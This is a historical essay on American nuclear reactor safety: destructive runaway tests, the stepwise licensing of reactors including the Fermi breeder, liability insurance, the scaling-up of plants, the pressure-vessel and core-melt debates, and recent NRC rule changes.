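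For the final test, the team predicted a peak power of 2.3 billion watts and an energy release of 33 megawatt-seconds. They waited two weeks for the right weather and ran it on 5 November 1962. The power rose with a period of 3.2 milliseconds and peaked at the predicted level, and the reactor released 31 megawatt-seconds. These predictions were much more accurate than the ones for BORAX-I. Steam shut the reactor down as expected, and the pressure from boiling was about 35 pounds per square inch.

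Then, 15 milliseconds after the peak, when the power had already dropped below 5 percent of its maximum, the core exploded. The pressure rose from nearly zero to about 2,800 pounds per square inch in less than a third of a millisecond, and dented gauges on two sides of the core indicated about 4,000.

Miller and colleagues had warned before the test that an explosion was possible, but only because BORAX-I had exploded. After 53 runs with the same core, they could predict the next power surge within a few percent, yet nothing in those runs indicated that the core would explode. I think this is the most useful finding of the series for anyone who relies on gradual testing.

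The team thought a steam explosion was the most likely cause. The buckled plates had trapped pockets of water, and molten metal running onto the water could have flashed it to steam and scattered more hot metal, which would have made still more steam. To test the chemical explanation, the team analysed the debris and estimated that about 200 grams of aluminium had reacted with water and released about 4 megawatt-seconds of energy, probably after the first blast had broken up the fuel. They suggested that BORAX-I had exploded in the same way, not because its self-shutdown had failed.

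In the SPERT test, less than 0.7 percent of the fission products escaped into the air. Monitors found no radioactive iodine, and calculations put its release below 0.01 percent. The 1962 siting method assumed that a quarter of a melted core's iodine would end up in the containment air. The test is only weak evidence that the method was very cautious, because the SPERT core sat under four and a half feet of water and nearly all its fission products came from the final burst.

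### A rocket reactor in Nevada

The largest of these tests involved Kiwi, a nuclear rocket engine. Los Alamos was developing it and needed to know what would happen if its reactor ran away on the launch pad. *Description of the Kiwi-TNT Excursion and Related Experiments* (King, Ackworth, Geer and colleagues, 1966) gives the behaviour of the core's materials as the main uncertainty. The graphite core normally ran at more than 2,200°C, and in an accident it might reach 4,000 to 4,500°C. Only vaporised graphite would produce enough pressure to break up the core, and no laboratory could reproduce those conditions to measure how much energy that took.

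Los Alamos built a full-size reactor to destroy, using about 800 fuel elements that had failed inspection for the rocket programme. The drums that controlled the reactor normally turned too slowly for the test, so engineers modified them to turn almost a hundred times faster. On 12 January 1965 the drums swung outward and the power rose with a period as short as 0.6 milliseconds. The reactor produced 3.1 × 10²⁰ fissions, or about 10,000 megawatt-seconds. This was about a third of the 10²¹ or so fissions the planners had wanted in order to match the worst accident they had in mind, but the report describes it as within the predicted limits.

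| Event | Period (milliseconds) | Peak power (billion watts) | Energy (megawatt-seconds) | Energy expected or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BORAX-I, 1954 | 2.6 | 13 to 20 | 135 | 80 |
| SL-1, 1961 (accident) | about 4 | about 20 | about 130 | none |
| SPERT I, 1962 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 31 | 33 |
| Kiwi-TNT, 1965 | 0.6 | about 3,500 | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Los Alamos adjusted the uncertain numbers in its accident calculations until the calculations matched the test. King and colleagues expected that they could then confidently predict any other type of accident. That seems too strong. The test did provide a measurement that nobody could get in a laboratory, but a reactor crushed in a fall or flooded with water would run away differently, and a model fitted to one explosion still has to be checked against another.

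The three tests showed how much energy a given runaway released and what it did to that particular core. They could not show how often a runaway would start by accident, because engineers started each one themselves. The tests could also disprove a general claim of safety. One showed that steam would not always protect the fuel, even though seventy earlier runaways had been harmless.

### "Ten years behind the times"

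While the SPERT team was blowing up its core, the ACRS was becoming impatient with the AEC's safety research. Reviewers now worried most about a loss of coolant, in which decay heat melts the fuel. The SPERT tests revealed little about this kind of accident because they lasted a fraction of a second and used cores with almost no decay heat.

In December 1962 the committee's chairman, Franklin Gifford, told the AEC's general manager that some of the SPERT findings would be useful, but that other experiments the committee wanted would be more fruitful than some already done. The general manager replied that the AEC would follow some of the recommendations and that it had delayed others because of the budget. In private, one committee member called much of the programme a "man-sized boondoggle". Another, Theos Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said privately that it was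 "approximately ten years behind the times" and wanted research on likely accidents in the reactors that companies were building.

The committee also doubted the AEC's work on how fission products escape from melting fuel. Laboratories at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven were melting samples of no more than 30 grams, and members were not convinced that they could learn much from this about a core weighing many tons. In two 1963 letters, the next chairman, David Hall, stressed that utilities were using safety equipment to justify sites that would otherwise be unacceptable, so the AEC had to find out whether the equipment worked.

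Dwight Ink, an assistant general manager at the AEC, gave the agency's answer, which the division that ran the research had drafted. He argued that the small experiments were more useful than the committee thought. He also announced larger ones, including a pilot plant at Oak Ridge to study fission products under accident conditions, tests of containment equipment at Hanford and a study of why pipes break. The committee's specialists found the first pilot-plant results ambiguous and expected little from the Hanford tests, which would use simulated fission products.

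A second group of outside advisers reviewed the programme in 1965 and took a middle position. They called it "useful, necessary, and not wasteful of funds or personnel", but shared the doubts about the pilot plant and the Hanford tests. They also found that the regulators had too little say in planning the research. The division that ran the research existed mainly to develop new reactors, and safety was only part of its work.

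Spending on safety research rose from about $24 million in fiscal year 1963 to an estimated $35 million in 1966, so money was only part of the problem. In 1965 the AEC set up a steering committee to decide which experiments mattered most. It met fourteen times between August and November without ranking them, partly because its members believed existing reactors were safe and saw no hurry.

The critics had the stronger argument about the direction of the testing. Runaways were easier to stage, since a small, fresh core in an open tank was enough. A realistic loss-of-coolant test needed a pressurised reactor that had run long enough to build up decay heat. The AEC was planning one, called LOFT, but its final test had slipped to 1969. Until then, the AEC would be approving large plants whose emergency cooling nobody had tested on a real reactor core.

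## Licensing a reactor in steps

The AEC could approve a reactor with open safety questions because it did not have to settle everything at once. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for two main approvals, a construction permit and an operating licence, and the AEC added smaller steps around them. By about 1960, an application for a new type of power reactor went through this sequence:

| Step | What the company had to show | What it could leave open | What the AEC could still do |
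|---|---|---|---|
| Application with a preliminary hazards report | The site, the general design and the worst credible accident | Detailed design and unfinished research | Ask for more, or refuse |
| Review by AEC staff and the ACRS | That the known problems looked solvable | Exactly how to solve them | Demand experiments, more land or stronger containment |
| Public hearing (compulsory from 1957) | Its case, under questioning | The same problems | Change or reject the permit |
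| Construction permit | "Reasonable assurance" that this general type of reactor could run safely at the site | Proof that this particular reactor would | Refuse a licence later |
| Final hazards report | The finished design, research results and operating limits | Measurements that need a working reactor | Reopen any question |
| Operating licence | That the public would have adequate protection | Behaviour at high power | Set binding limits on operation |
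| Fuel loading and low-power tests | That the core and control rods behaved as calculated | Behaviour at high power | Hold the reactor at low power |
| Rise to full power | Good results at each level before the next | Wear and rare failures | Stop the rise or suspend the licence |

The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) quotes the regulation that allowed permits to be issued with much still unresolved. A company that could not yet supply some technical information had to say what was missing, why, and when it would provide it. It could then build under a "provisional" permit, which had a completion deadline.

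Low-power tests were useful because a reactor's decay heat is proportional to the power it has been running at. After shutdown, a core that ran at 1 megawatt gives off 1/200 as much heat as the same core would after running for the same time at 200 megawatts.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Cisler named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, which has no water to slow its neutrons. The neutrons not needed to sustain the chain reaction turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, and the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn in air and explode on contact with water.

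PRDC wanted to produce 100 megawatts of electricity. Most American experience with breeders came from EBR-I, a 1951 reactor in Idaho with an output of less than two megawatts. EBR-I also had a worrying fault. Under some conditions, its chain reaction grew stronger as the core heated up, instead of weakening as it should. In November 1955 experimenters reduced the coolant flow to study this. The operator misunderstood an order and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones, and part of the core melted within seconds. Analysts later attributed this fault to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

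The ACRS wrote to the AEC on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure PRDC could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It also doubted that the AEC's research would supply the answers before the planned start-up. Mazuzan and Walker report that the members disagreed about how far experiments could settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 percent. Some members wanted a full prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

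Brooks was one of the optimists, but he thought the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against a licence. Experiments could answer questions people had already thought of. A prototype would also reveal surprises. He wrote that many of these would be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown but was more hopeful that the questions could be resolved in time. PRDC promised many of the experiments that the committee had asked for. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, with Thomas Murray opposed. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said they were doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", because waiting for reasonable assurance might delay an important programme.

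The AEC handled the decision badly. In June, before the AEC had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The next day, Murray read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee. When Congress's atomic energy committee then asked for the full letter, the AEC would send it only with a request for confidentiality, though its licensing chief had already given the company a copy. The AEC admitted in October that requesting confidentiality had been a mistake.

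### The unions go to court

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit. They favoured nuclear power but wanted the government to build the first reactors, so safety was not their only motive. The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and produced nearly 4,000 pages of transcript. Under questioning, four ACRS members said they stood by the 1956 letter, though they said research had progressed since then.

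Hans Bethe, a physicist advising PRDC, explained how the company could safely check its reactor for EBR-I's fault. Engineers would make the reactor's power rise and fall slightly and measure how it responded. Bethe said that tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat would predict any instability at 300. Manson Benedict of the ACRS accepted the principle but wanted the cause of EBR-I's behaviour established before anyone ran such tests near Detroit.

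Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". Congress declined to authorise money for the contract, but construction continued. The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, but conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of a large release.

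In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the unions, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. A year later the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, and that the AEC could leave its definitive finding until PRDC applied to operate the plant. He reasoned that problems that seemed insoluble might be solved later, perhaps during construction.

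### October 1966

The AEC licensed the Fermi reactor in 1963 to run at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, and the operators started the chain reaction that August. The AEC kept this limit until December 1965, then allowed a gradual rise towards 200 megawatts. By then researchers had shown with a new EBR-I core that holding the fuel rods firmly removed the instability. EBR-II, a larger breeder in Idaho that the ACRS had wanted to learn from, had also been producing power since 1964.

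On 5 October 1966 the operators noticed odd readings while raising the reactor's power. At about 31 megawatts, radiation alarms went off in the containment building, and the operators shut the reactor down about ten minutes later. Parts of two fuel assemblies had melted. Nobody was injured, and very little radioactivity escaped the building.

Investigators eventually found that a loose sheet of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium. The builders had added such sheets late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel if the core melted. The instability that had dominated the hearing never appeared. Brooks had expected this kind of surprise, and Lewis had warned after the NRX accident that extra safety devices could themselves cause accidents.

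The slow rise in power probably limited the damage, since the core was making less than a sixth of the heat the licence allowed. But the tests at each step were meant to check the physics of the core, and nobody had designed one to detect a loose sheet of metal. PRDC restarted the reactor in 1970. Two years later, when the company was short of money, the AEC refused to extend its licence.

### Whether a regulator can still say no

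The main objection to licensing in steps is that no regulator will refuse to let a finished plant run. Senator Hubert Humphrey raised it in the 1954 debate on the Atomic Energy Act, and Justice William Douglas made it the centre of his dissent in the Fermi case. Douglas wrote that once a company has spent millions, the momentum is on the company's side, and that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

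Brennan answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment, and that PRDC had knowingly accepted the risk of losing it. The AEC had called the idea that the investment would pressure it to grant a license "quite absurd". Utilities, at least, took the risk of refusal seriously. In 1954 their spokesmen complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then not be allowed to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

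The record of outright refusals supports Douglas. The AEC seems never to have denied an operating licence to a finished power reactor. In January 1984, a licensing board of its successor, the NRC, denied one to the Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about the quality of construction, but the NRC licensed Byron later that year after further inspections. This doesn't prove that money decided these cases. Reviewers could get problems fixed along the way, and applicants with hopeless proposals could withdraw early, as Con Edison did at Ravenswood.

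The AEC also had powers short of refusal. It kept Fermi at 1 megawatt for more than two years, during which the plant sold no electricity. A regulator can impose that sort of delay, or a lower power limit, without forcing the owner to write off the whole investment, but neither measure changes where the reactor is. The ACRS members who wanted a remote prototype lost their best chance in August 1956, before PRDC had poured any concrete. A regulator that approves something in steps should first settle the choices that are hardest to reverse, but at Fermi the AEC left the site question for later.

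### Insurance without loss data

PRDC's investors could accept losing the reactor, but they did not want to face unlimited claims from its neighbours. Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there were none for power reactors. American insurers formed pools to share the risk and offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor. That was a very large sum for one industrial site, but less than 1 percent of the $7 billion in property damage that Brookhaven had estimated for the worst case.

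Congress filled part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. Owners of large power reactors had to buy all the private insurance available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Owners paid the government $30 a year per megawatt of thermal capacity, so a plant like Dresden paid about $19,000. At that rate, the fees would cover a full $500 million payout only if one happened less than once in about 26,000 reactor-years, and nobody had the data to judge whether the fee was fair.

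Critics called this a subsidy, and rightly objected that capping liability gave owners less reason to pay for safety beyond what the regulator required, so more depended on the AEC's judgment. The insurers' caution, which critics also cited, was weak evidence that reactors were dangerous, because insurers limit their exposure to any large risk they can't price.

Partly because of the Fermi dispute, the Act also required the AEC to publish the ACRS's reports on power reactors and made licensing hearings compulsory.

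Congress intended the scheme to last ten years, by which time it hoped insurers would have enough experience to take over. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, and the Act now runs to the end of 2065. Private cover has risen to $500 million per site, and reactor owners have replaced the government in funding the next layer. They would all have to contribute after a serious accident, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion.

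### New reactor types today

Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which requires a company to settle the design before it builds. The NRC then mainly checks that the company has built what it promised. This is close to what the unions asked for, but it suits finished designs better than new ones. Most developers of novel reactors have gone back to the two-step process, including TerraPower, which applied in 2024 to build a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming.

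Under the current rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), an applicant with a novel design can use analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature works. This route also requires enough data to check the computer models for normal operation and specified accidents. Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype, and the NRC may impose extra conditions on its site, safety features or operation to protect the public during the tests. The rule therefore allows the remote prototype that some ACRS members wanted for Fermi, but does not generally require one.

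The NRC has been revising its rules quickly since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The main changes so far are:

- *A new licensing route.* Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, is an optional set of rules for many kinds of reactor, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It relies more on estimates of risk and less on rules written for water-cooled plants. Applicants still have to demonstrate safety features by analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience.
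- *Credit for government demonstrations.* In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has already authorised and tested. A company can use that earlier approval as evidence, but the NRC still requires it to address any changes in the design, site or safety assumptions.
- *A narrower role for the ACRS.* In November 2026 the NRC announced that the committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, as Newsroom America reported in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

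Reactor licensing rules may change further. The NRC proposed separate rules for very small reactors in May 2026, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to revise reactor licensing more broadly.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the changes by saying that regulators wrote the old rules when they knew much less about reactors and had poorer tools for analysing them. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, object that the hurry, largely due to AI companies' demand for electricity, puts undue pressure on regulators and makes them less independent.

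Nieh's argument is stronger for water-cooled reactors, which have decades of operating experience, than for designs that have hardly run. The demonstration rule could give reviewers the kind of evidence about those designs that Brooks wanted in 1956, depending on how long the demonstration reactor has run and how closely the commercial plant resembles it. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so relying on its approvals brings back some of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end by abolishing the AEC.

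Under the new rule, the ACRS would still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi, but it might miss a fault in an ordinary part. The metal sheet that blocked Fermi's coolant was not one of the novel features the committee had worried about.

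## Building reactors far larger than any yet operated

Licensing in steps let the AEC learn about a plant while its owner built and tested it. In the 1960s utilities began ordering plants several times as large as any that had operated, and the AEC had to rule on dozens of them before it could learn much from the first.

Dresden I, with an output of 180 megawatts of electricity, was still the largest commercial power reactor in the United States in 1966. (The first Indian Point plant sent out more electricity, but it burned oil to heat its steam further.) The table compares Dresden I with some of the plants that utilities ordered in the meantime, using Walker's figures in megawatts of electricity:

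| Year of order | Largest commercial reactor running | Plant ordered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Dresden I, 180 | Oyster Creek, New Jersey, 515 | 2.9 |
| 1965 | Dresden I, 180 | Dresden II, Illinois, 715 | 4.0 |
| 1965 | Dresden I, 180 | Indian Point II, New York, 916 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | Dresden I, 180 | Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1,065 for each of two reactors | 5.9 |

Oyster Creek did not enter service until 1969. In the six years after the plant was ordered, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

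### Why utilities bought them

In 1963 General Electric had not sold a power reactor for two years. To win the Oyster Creek order, it offered the whole plant for a fixed $66 million, about $128 per kilowatt, and agreed to obtain the permits. The industry called this a turnkey contract, because in theory the utility only had to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could be cheaper than coal power. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Both companies stopped in 1966, after losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

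To make reactors pay without such losses, the makers relied on size. A plant with twice the output does not need twice as many sites, foundations or control rooms. Thompson and Beckerley (1964), in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, gave the example of the Connecticut Yankee plant, which would produce about three times as much power as the Yankee plant at Rowe for about twice the money. With C for cost and P for output, that works out as

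$$C \propto P^{0.63}$$

If the same relation held up to the size of Browns Ferry, a kilowatt there would cost about half as much as at a plant the size of Dresden I. But the exponent comes from two plants, one of them still under construction.

Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American power companies, made a similar objection to the Oyster Creek price, which General Electric had based on extrapolation. Manufacturers had been enlarging coal plants by extrapolation since the early 1950s, with generous margins for error, and this seemed to work at first. By the late 1960s, the biggest coal units were having problems. One utility executive, who had hoped they would run like the older ones, reported, "They sure as hell don't." Utilities had already ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

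### How size changed the hazard

The decay-heat formula in the 1955 Geneva paper gives about 41 megawatts of heat one hour after shutdown for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, and less than 9 for Dresden I. If the core melts and collects in one mass, that heat has to escape through its surface. Five times as much molten fuel in the same shape has less than three times the surface area, so each square metre must carry about 1.7 times as much heat. Molten fuel might therefore keep melting its way downward in a large plant when it would cool and harden in a small one.

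Designers were also getting more power out of each part of the core. In a simple core, the middle runs much hotter than the edges, and the hottest fuel limits the core's total power. Engineers can raise that total by evening out the heat, but this brings much more of the fuel close to its limit. Thompson and Beckerley warned that a disturbance would then probably melt more fuel.

The core sits in a pressure vessel, a steel tank full of hot water under pressure. For a cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, with pressure p inside, the stress in the wall is roughly

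$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t}$$

A vessel twice as wide needs a wall twice as thick to keep the stress the same. In the largest plants the walls would be 10 to 14 inches thick, and the ACRS wanted to know whether steel that thick was as sound and uniform as thinner plate. Neutrons from the core also make the steel more brittle over the years.

Containments should have grown along with reactors, because steam and hot gas reach a higher pressure in a smaller space. According to Walker, the makers did not enlarge the containments in proportion to the reactors.

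### The pressure vessel letter

Until 1965 reviewers assumed that a pressure vessel would not burst. Experts thought a gross failure was not credible, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a code for building nuclear vessels in 1963. A large split could drain the water from the core and disable the safety systems, and the vessel's lid might fly off and break through the containment.

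Rogers McCullough, a former ACRS chairman who had co-written the Geneva paper, questioned this in April 1965. The industry was relying on the record of ordinary pressure vessels, which he accepted had been excellent for fifty years. But regular inspections and repairs had helped to produce that record, and nobody was inspecting and repairing reactor vessels in this way. Research on how radiation changes metals had also barely started.

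The issue became urgent during the review of Dresden II, a plant forty miles from Chicago. David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne and a member of the ACRS, pressed General Electric about what would happen if the vessel broke. A company representative said the containment could withstand a partial break but not "a complete break". The committee was divided over whether such a break was credible. On 24 November 1965, it approved the plant because the site was fairly remote, and sent the AEC a letter of warning the same day.

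In the letter, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the committee called the probability of a sudden major failure "very low" and said there was no undue hazard to the public. It asked for better stress analysis and better inspection, in the factory and during the vessel's life. It also wanted designers to find ways to limit the damage if a vessel burst, such as strengthening the containment against pressure and flying metal, or providing core cooling that would work even after the vessel had moved and split. The committee thought such features would become desirable, "even prudent", as reactors grew and moved closer to cities.

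When the AEC released the letter, it took the unprecedented step of attaching its own statement, which promised prompt attention and more research. Industry spokesmen were angrier. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," said one. Another asked where it would stop if the committee kept thinking up things to protect against. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero".

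Earlier that year, the ACRS had criticized the AEC's staff for opposing a plant at Bodega Bay, California. The staff had objected partly because nobody could test the plant's protection against earthquakes, and the ACRS had replied that engineers cannot test everything and must rely on physics and "properly verified engineering principles". The critics could quote this reply against the committee's position on vessels, but the two positions were hardly inconsistent. McCullough had given specific reasons why nobody had yet verified the principles for these vessels, and inspection was a practical remedy.

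The ACRS got about half of what it wanted. In August 1967 the AEC staff published detailed criteria for designing, making and inspecting vessels. The industry complained that some were impossible to meet, but ASME eventually adopted a number of them. By July 1968 the committee was pleased with the progress on manufacture and inspection. It saw much less progress on designs that could survive a burst vessel, and the staff largely ignored its advice on them.

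Commercial water-cooled reactors have since run for well over 10,000 reactor-years worldwide without a steel pressure vessel bursting in service. By the 3/n rule, that record is still compatible with a rate as high as about one in 3,300 per reactor-year. It is consistent with the committee's "very low", but it still does not prove the zero that Babcock and Wilcox claimed.

### The China syndrome

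The committee's next worry was more serious because it did not depend on the reactor vessel bursting. In the summer of 1966 the ACRS was reviewing Indian Point II and Dresden III, a copy of Dresden II. Theos Thompson expected the Dresden III review to be easy. But in June members asked what a melted core would do to the plant, and neither General Electric nor the utility had a satisfactory answer.

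The molten fuel might melt through the bottom of the vessel, then through the concrete floor of the containment and into the ground. This was called the China syndrome, because the fuel would be heading down toward the other side of the earth. In practice it would harden within about 100 feet, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a short history of the period. The fuel might also break the containment from inside, by causing a steam explosion or releasing explosive gases.

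Reviewers had been treating a full core melt and a loss of containment as independent events, although the melt could cause the loss of containment. Walter Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, describes how Okrent later searched the records to find out when people first realised this. In minutes from November 1965, reviewers still treated the two as independent. Suppose that a core melts once in 10,000 reactor-years and that a containment fails one time in 100 (both figures are illustrative). If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a million reactor-years. If a melted core always breaks the containment, they coincide once in 10,000 reactor-years.

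Neither manufacturer knew how to stop a melted core, so both concentrated on keeping the core from melting. General Electric added a system to flood the core at Dresden II and III, in addition to the sprays and injection pumps already planned. Westinghouse gave Indian Point II two independent flooding systems. It also proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not regard it as proven or as a primary safeguard.

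The ACRS approved both plants on 16 August 1966. In its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), it asked for emergency pumps with more capacity and wanted to review the final design before Con Edison made "irrevocable commitments" to build it. A year later Elizabeth Hogan, a witness at congressional hearings on licensing, asked in a letter to Congress's atomic energy committee whether the company was obliged to wait for that review. The licensing board had said only that it was reasonable to expect Con Edison to keep the reviewers informed.

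The committee also drafted a letter urging the AEC to seek ways for a reactor to withstand a core melt even if the emergency cooling failed. It wanted advanced designs within two years. On 8 September the commissioners asked the ACRS not to send the letter. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that it would harm the industry, and some local people were already opposing Indian Point II. He offered a task force instead. Some ACRS members protested that they had voted for the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee gave way. In October it included a milder version of the request in a long list of research needs in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966).

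### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and a former member of the ACRS, chaired the twelve-member task force. Six members came from industry and the other five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the ACRS in December 1966 that this membership might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority considered publishing a dissent because they thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact", but settled for changes to the text. The AEC had asked for the report in about two months, but it took a year.

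The report, published in October 1967, was the first official public statement that a loss of coolant could lead to a broken containment. The task force wrote that nobody knew enough to be certain that existing containments would hold if the emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted. It thought the melted fuel would probably get through in a few hours to a few days. It therefore focused on preventing a melt. It judged that existing emergency cooling systems deserved "sufficient reliance", recommended more research and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves, and proposed only a small effort on ways to hold a melted core.

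The AEC tried to release the report quietly. Its press notice did not describe the findings, and the agency removed the report's number, which made copies harder to order.

The AEC's own regulatory staff thought the task force had been too optimistic about emergency cooling, and told the ACRS that existing test data "fall short of covering these areas adequately". In April 1967 the ACRS had complained that researchers studying emergency cooling paid too little attention to fuel that had lost its original shape. Early in 1968 reviewers became concerned that this could happen when steam reacts with the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel, as it does at high temperatures. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and can make the tubes so brittle that they shatter, leaving a heap that water may not be able to cool. Joseph Lieberman, who ran the AEC's safety research, concluded that the safety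 margin of current designs was "not large, at best".

The AEC went on issuing construction permits. It required new plants to have emergency cooling comparable to that at Dresden III or Indian Point II, and owners of plants under construction agreed to improve theirs. Some older plants had virtually none, and the staff told their owners to make studying the problem their top priority. General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might justify relaxing the requirements for equipment that limits the consequences of an accident. Clifford Beck rejected this, saying that plants needed both until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

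The decision also undermined the siting calculation behind 10 CFR 100, which assumed the containment would survive a melted core. The Ergen report said nobody could count on this in a large plant, but the AEC kept using the calculation. Whether the calculation protected people nearby now depended mainly on the emergency cooling, which it left out. The dispute over that equipment lasted into the 1970s.

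### A limit on size

The AEC had no general limit on reactor size until 5 March 1973, when it announced that it would accept new applications only for plants of up to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or about 1,300 of electricity. That was six times the heat output of Dresden I. The AEC's regulatory staff said that each increase in size had brought design changes and longer reviews, and that the limit would stay until there was enough experience with larger plants. The AEC also wanted companies to standardise their designs, which was difficult while new plants kept getting bigger.

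In May 1973 the AEC put the limit into a regulatory guide, *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*. A revision that December extended the limit to all reactor types until at least January 1979. The staff promised to review the operating history of large plants carefully before raising it.

The AEC set the limit only after planned plants had grown from about 600 megawatts of electricity in 1965 to slightly above 1,300 in 1973. It fixed the maximum at roughly that larger size, when the first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were only starting up. The limit prevented another jump in size but left the industry free to build at a scale that nobody had yet operated. The NRC formally withdrew the limit in 2007. Its notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007), cited the substantial experience with large plants since 1979 and noted that the NRC had already approved designs above the limit.

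### What the jump cost

The promised savings mostly did not appear. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, they cost about three times the original estimate, excluding interest. Size was only one possible cause, since safety rules, designs and the economy all changed during construction.

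Cantor and Hewlett (1988), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They found that a larger plant would have been cheaper per kilowatt if builders could have finished it as quickly as a smaller one. But larger plants took longer to build, and the delay added more to the cost than the larger size saved. The early estimates had largely left out this effect.

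Large reactors also ran less reliably at first. In *Power Plant Performance* (1976), Charles Komanoff found that they produced a smaller share of their potential output than small reactors did, though many of them were also newer. Since the early 2000s, however, American reactors, most of them large, have averaged about 90 percent of their potential output.

### Whether the AEC was reckless

The AEC was less reckless than the table at the start of this section suggests, because the table compares orders with operating plants. Operating plants grew in smaller steps, from 180 megawatts to somewhat over 500 in the late 1960s, then to about 800 in 1970 and 1,100 in 1973. This meant the AEC could learn from each size before it licensed the next one to operate. It also kept large reactors out of city centres, and the ACRS, its most persistent critic on these questions, saw no need for it to stop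 issuing permits.

A weakness of this defence is that operating a 500-megawatt plant in 1969 could reveal a fault in time to change a valve or a procedure in an 1,100-megawatt plant, but the larger plant's builders had usually settled the size of its vessel and containment by then. If the AEC had issued new permits only for plants up to, say, twice the size of the largest one that had operated for a few years, the industry would have grown more slowly, and fewer plants would have needed changes during construction. Nothing in Walker's account suggests that the AEC seriously considered such a rule in the 1960s.

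The AEC handled the risk of a pressure vessel failure better than the risk of a melted core. Its advisers identified a possible vessel failure before one had happened, and within two years the staff had tightened the rules on manufacture and inspection. Inspectors could check every vessel against them. For melted cores, the AEC stopped relying on one barrier and relied instead on equipment that nobody had tested in a large reactor. It approved plants faster than ever, without waiting for LOFT. Relying on untested equipment might have been reasonable as a temporary measure if the AEC had limited permits until the tests were done.

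## Fixed design rules and the dispute over emergency cooling

Until 1965 the AEC had no general rules for designing a power reactor. Its staff and the ACRS judged each application separately, which was manageable while plants were few and no two were alike. But this left no written standard for how much technical evidence a utility had to supply. The problem became obvious in December 1964, when the licensing board for Oyster Creek granted a construction permit but gave the utility six months to supply more evidence. According to Walker, the AEC's own staff protested that the board wanted details companies had never had to provide so early, or in some cases at all.

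The AEC published 27 General Design Criteria for comment in November 1965, a new set of 70 in July 1967 and the final 55 in February 1971. The criteria stated aims and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. One early criterion required a plant's structures and equipment to keep working through the worst earthquake, flood or storm expected at the site. Engineers call a rule like this deterministic. A design passes if it survives the stated event, and nobody has to know how often the event happens.

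A fixed design rule can only require what engineers know how to build. According to Wellock, the 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if the emergency cooling failed completely. By 1967 no manufacturer could promise this for a large plant, so the AEC asked only for a "substantial margin" and wrote much more about emergency cooling.

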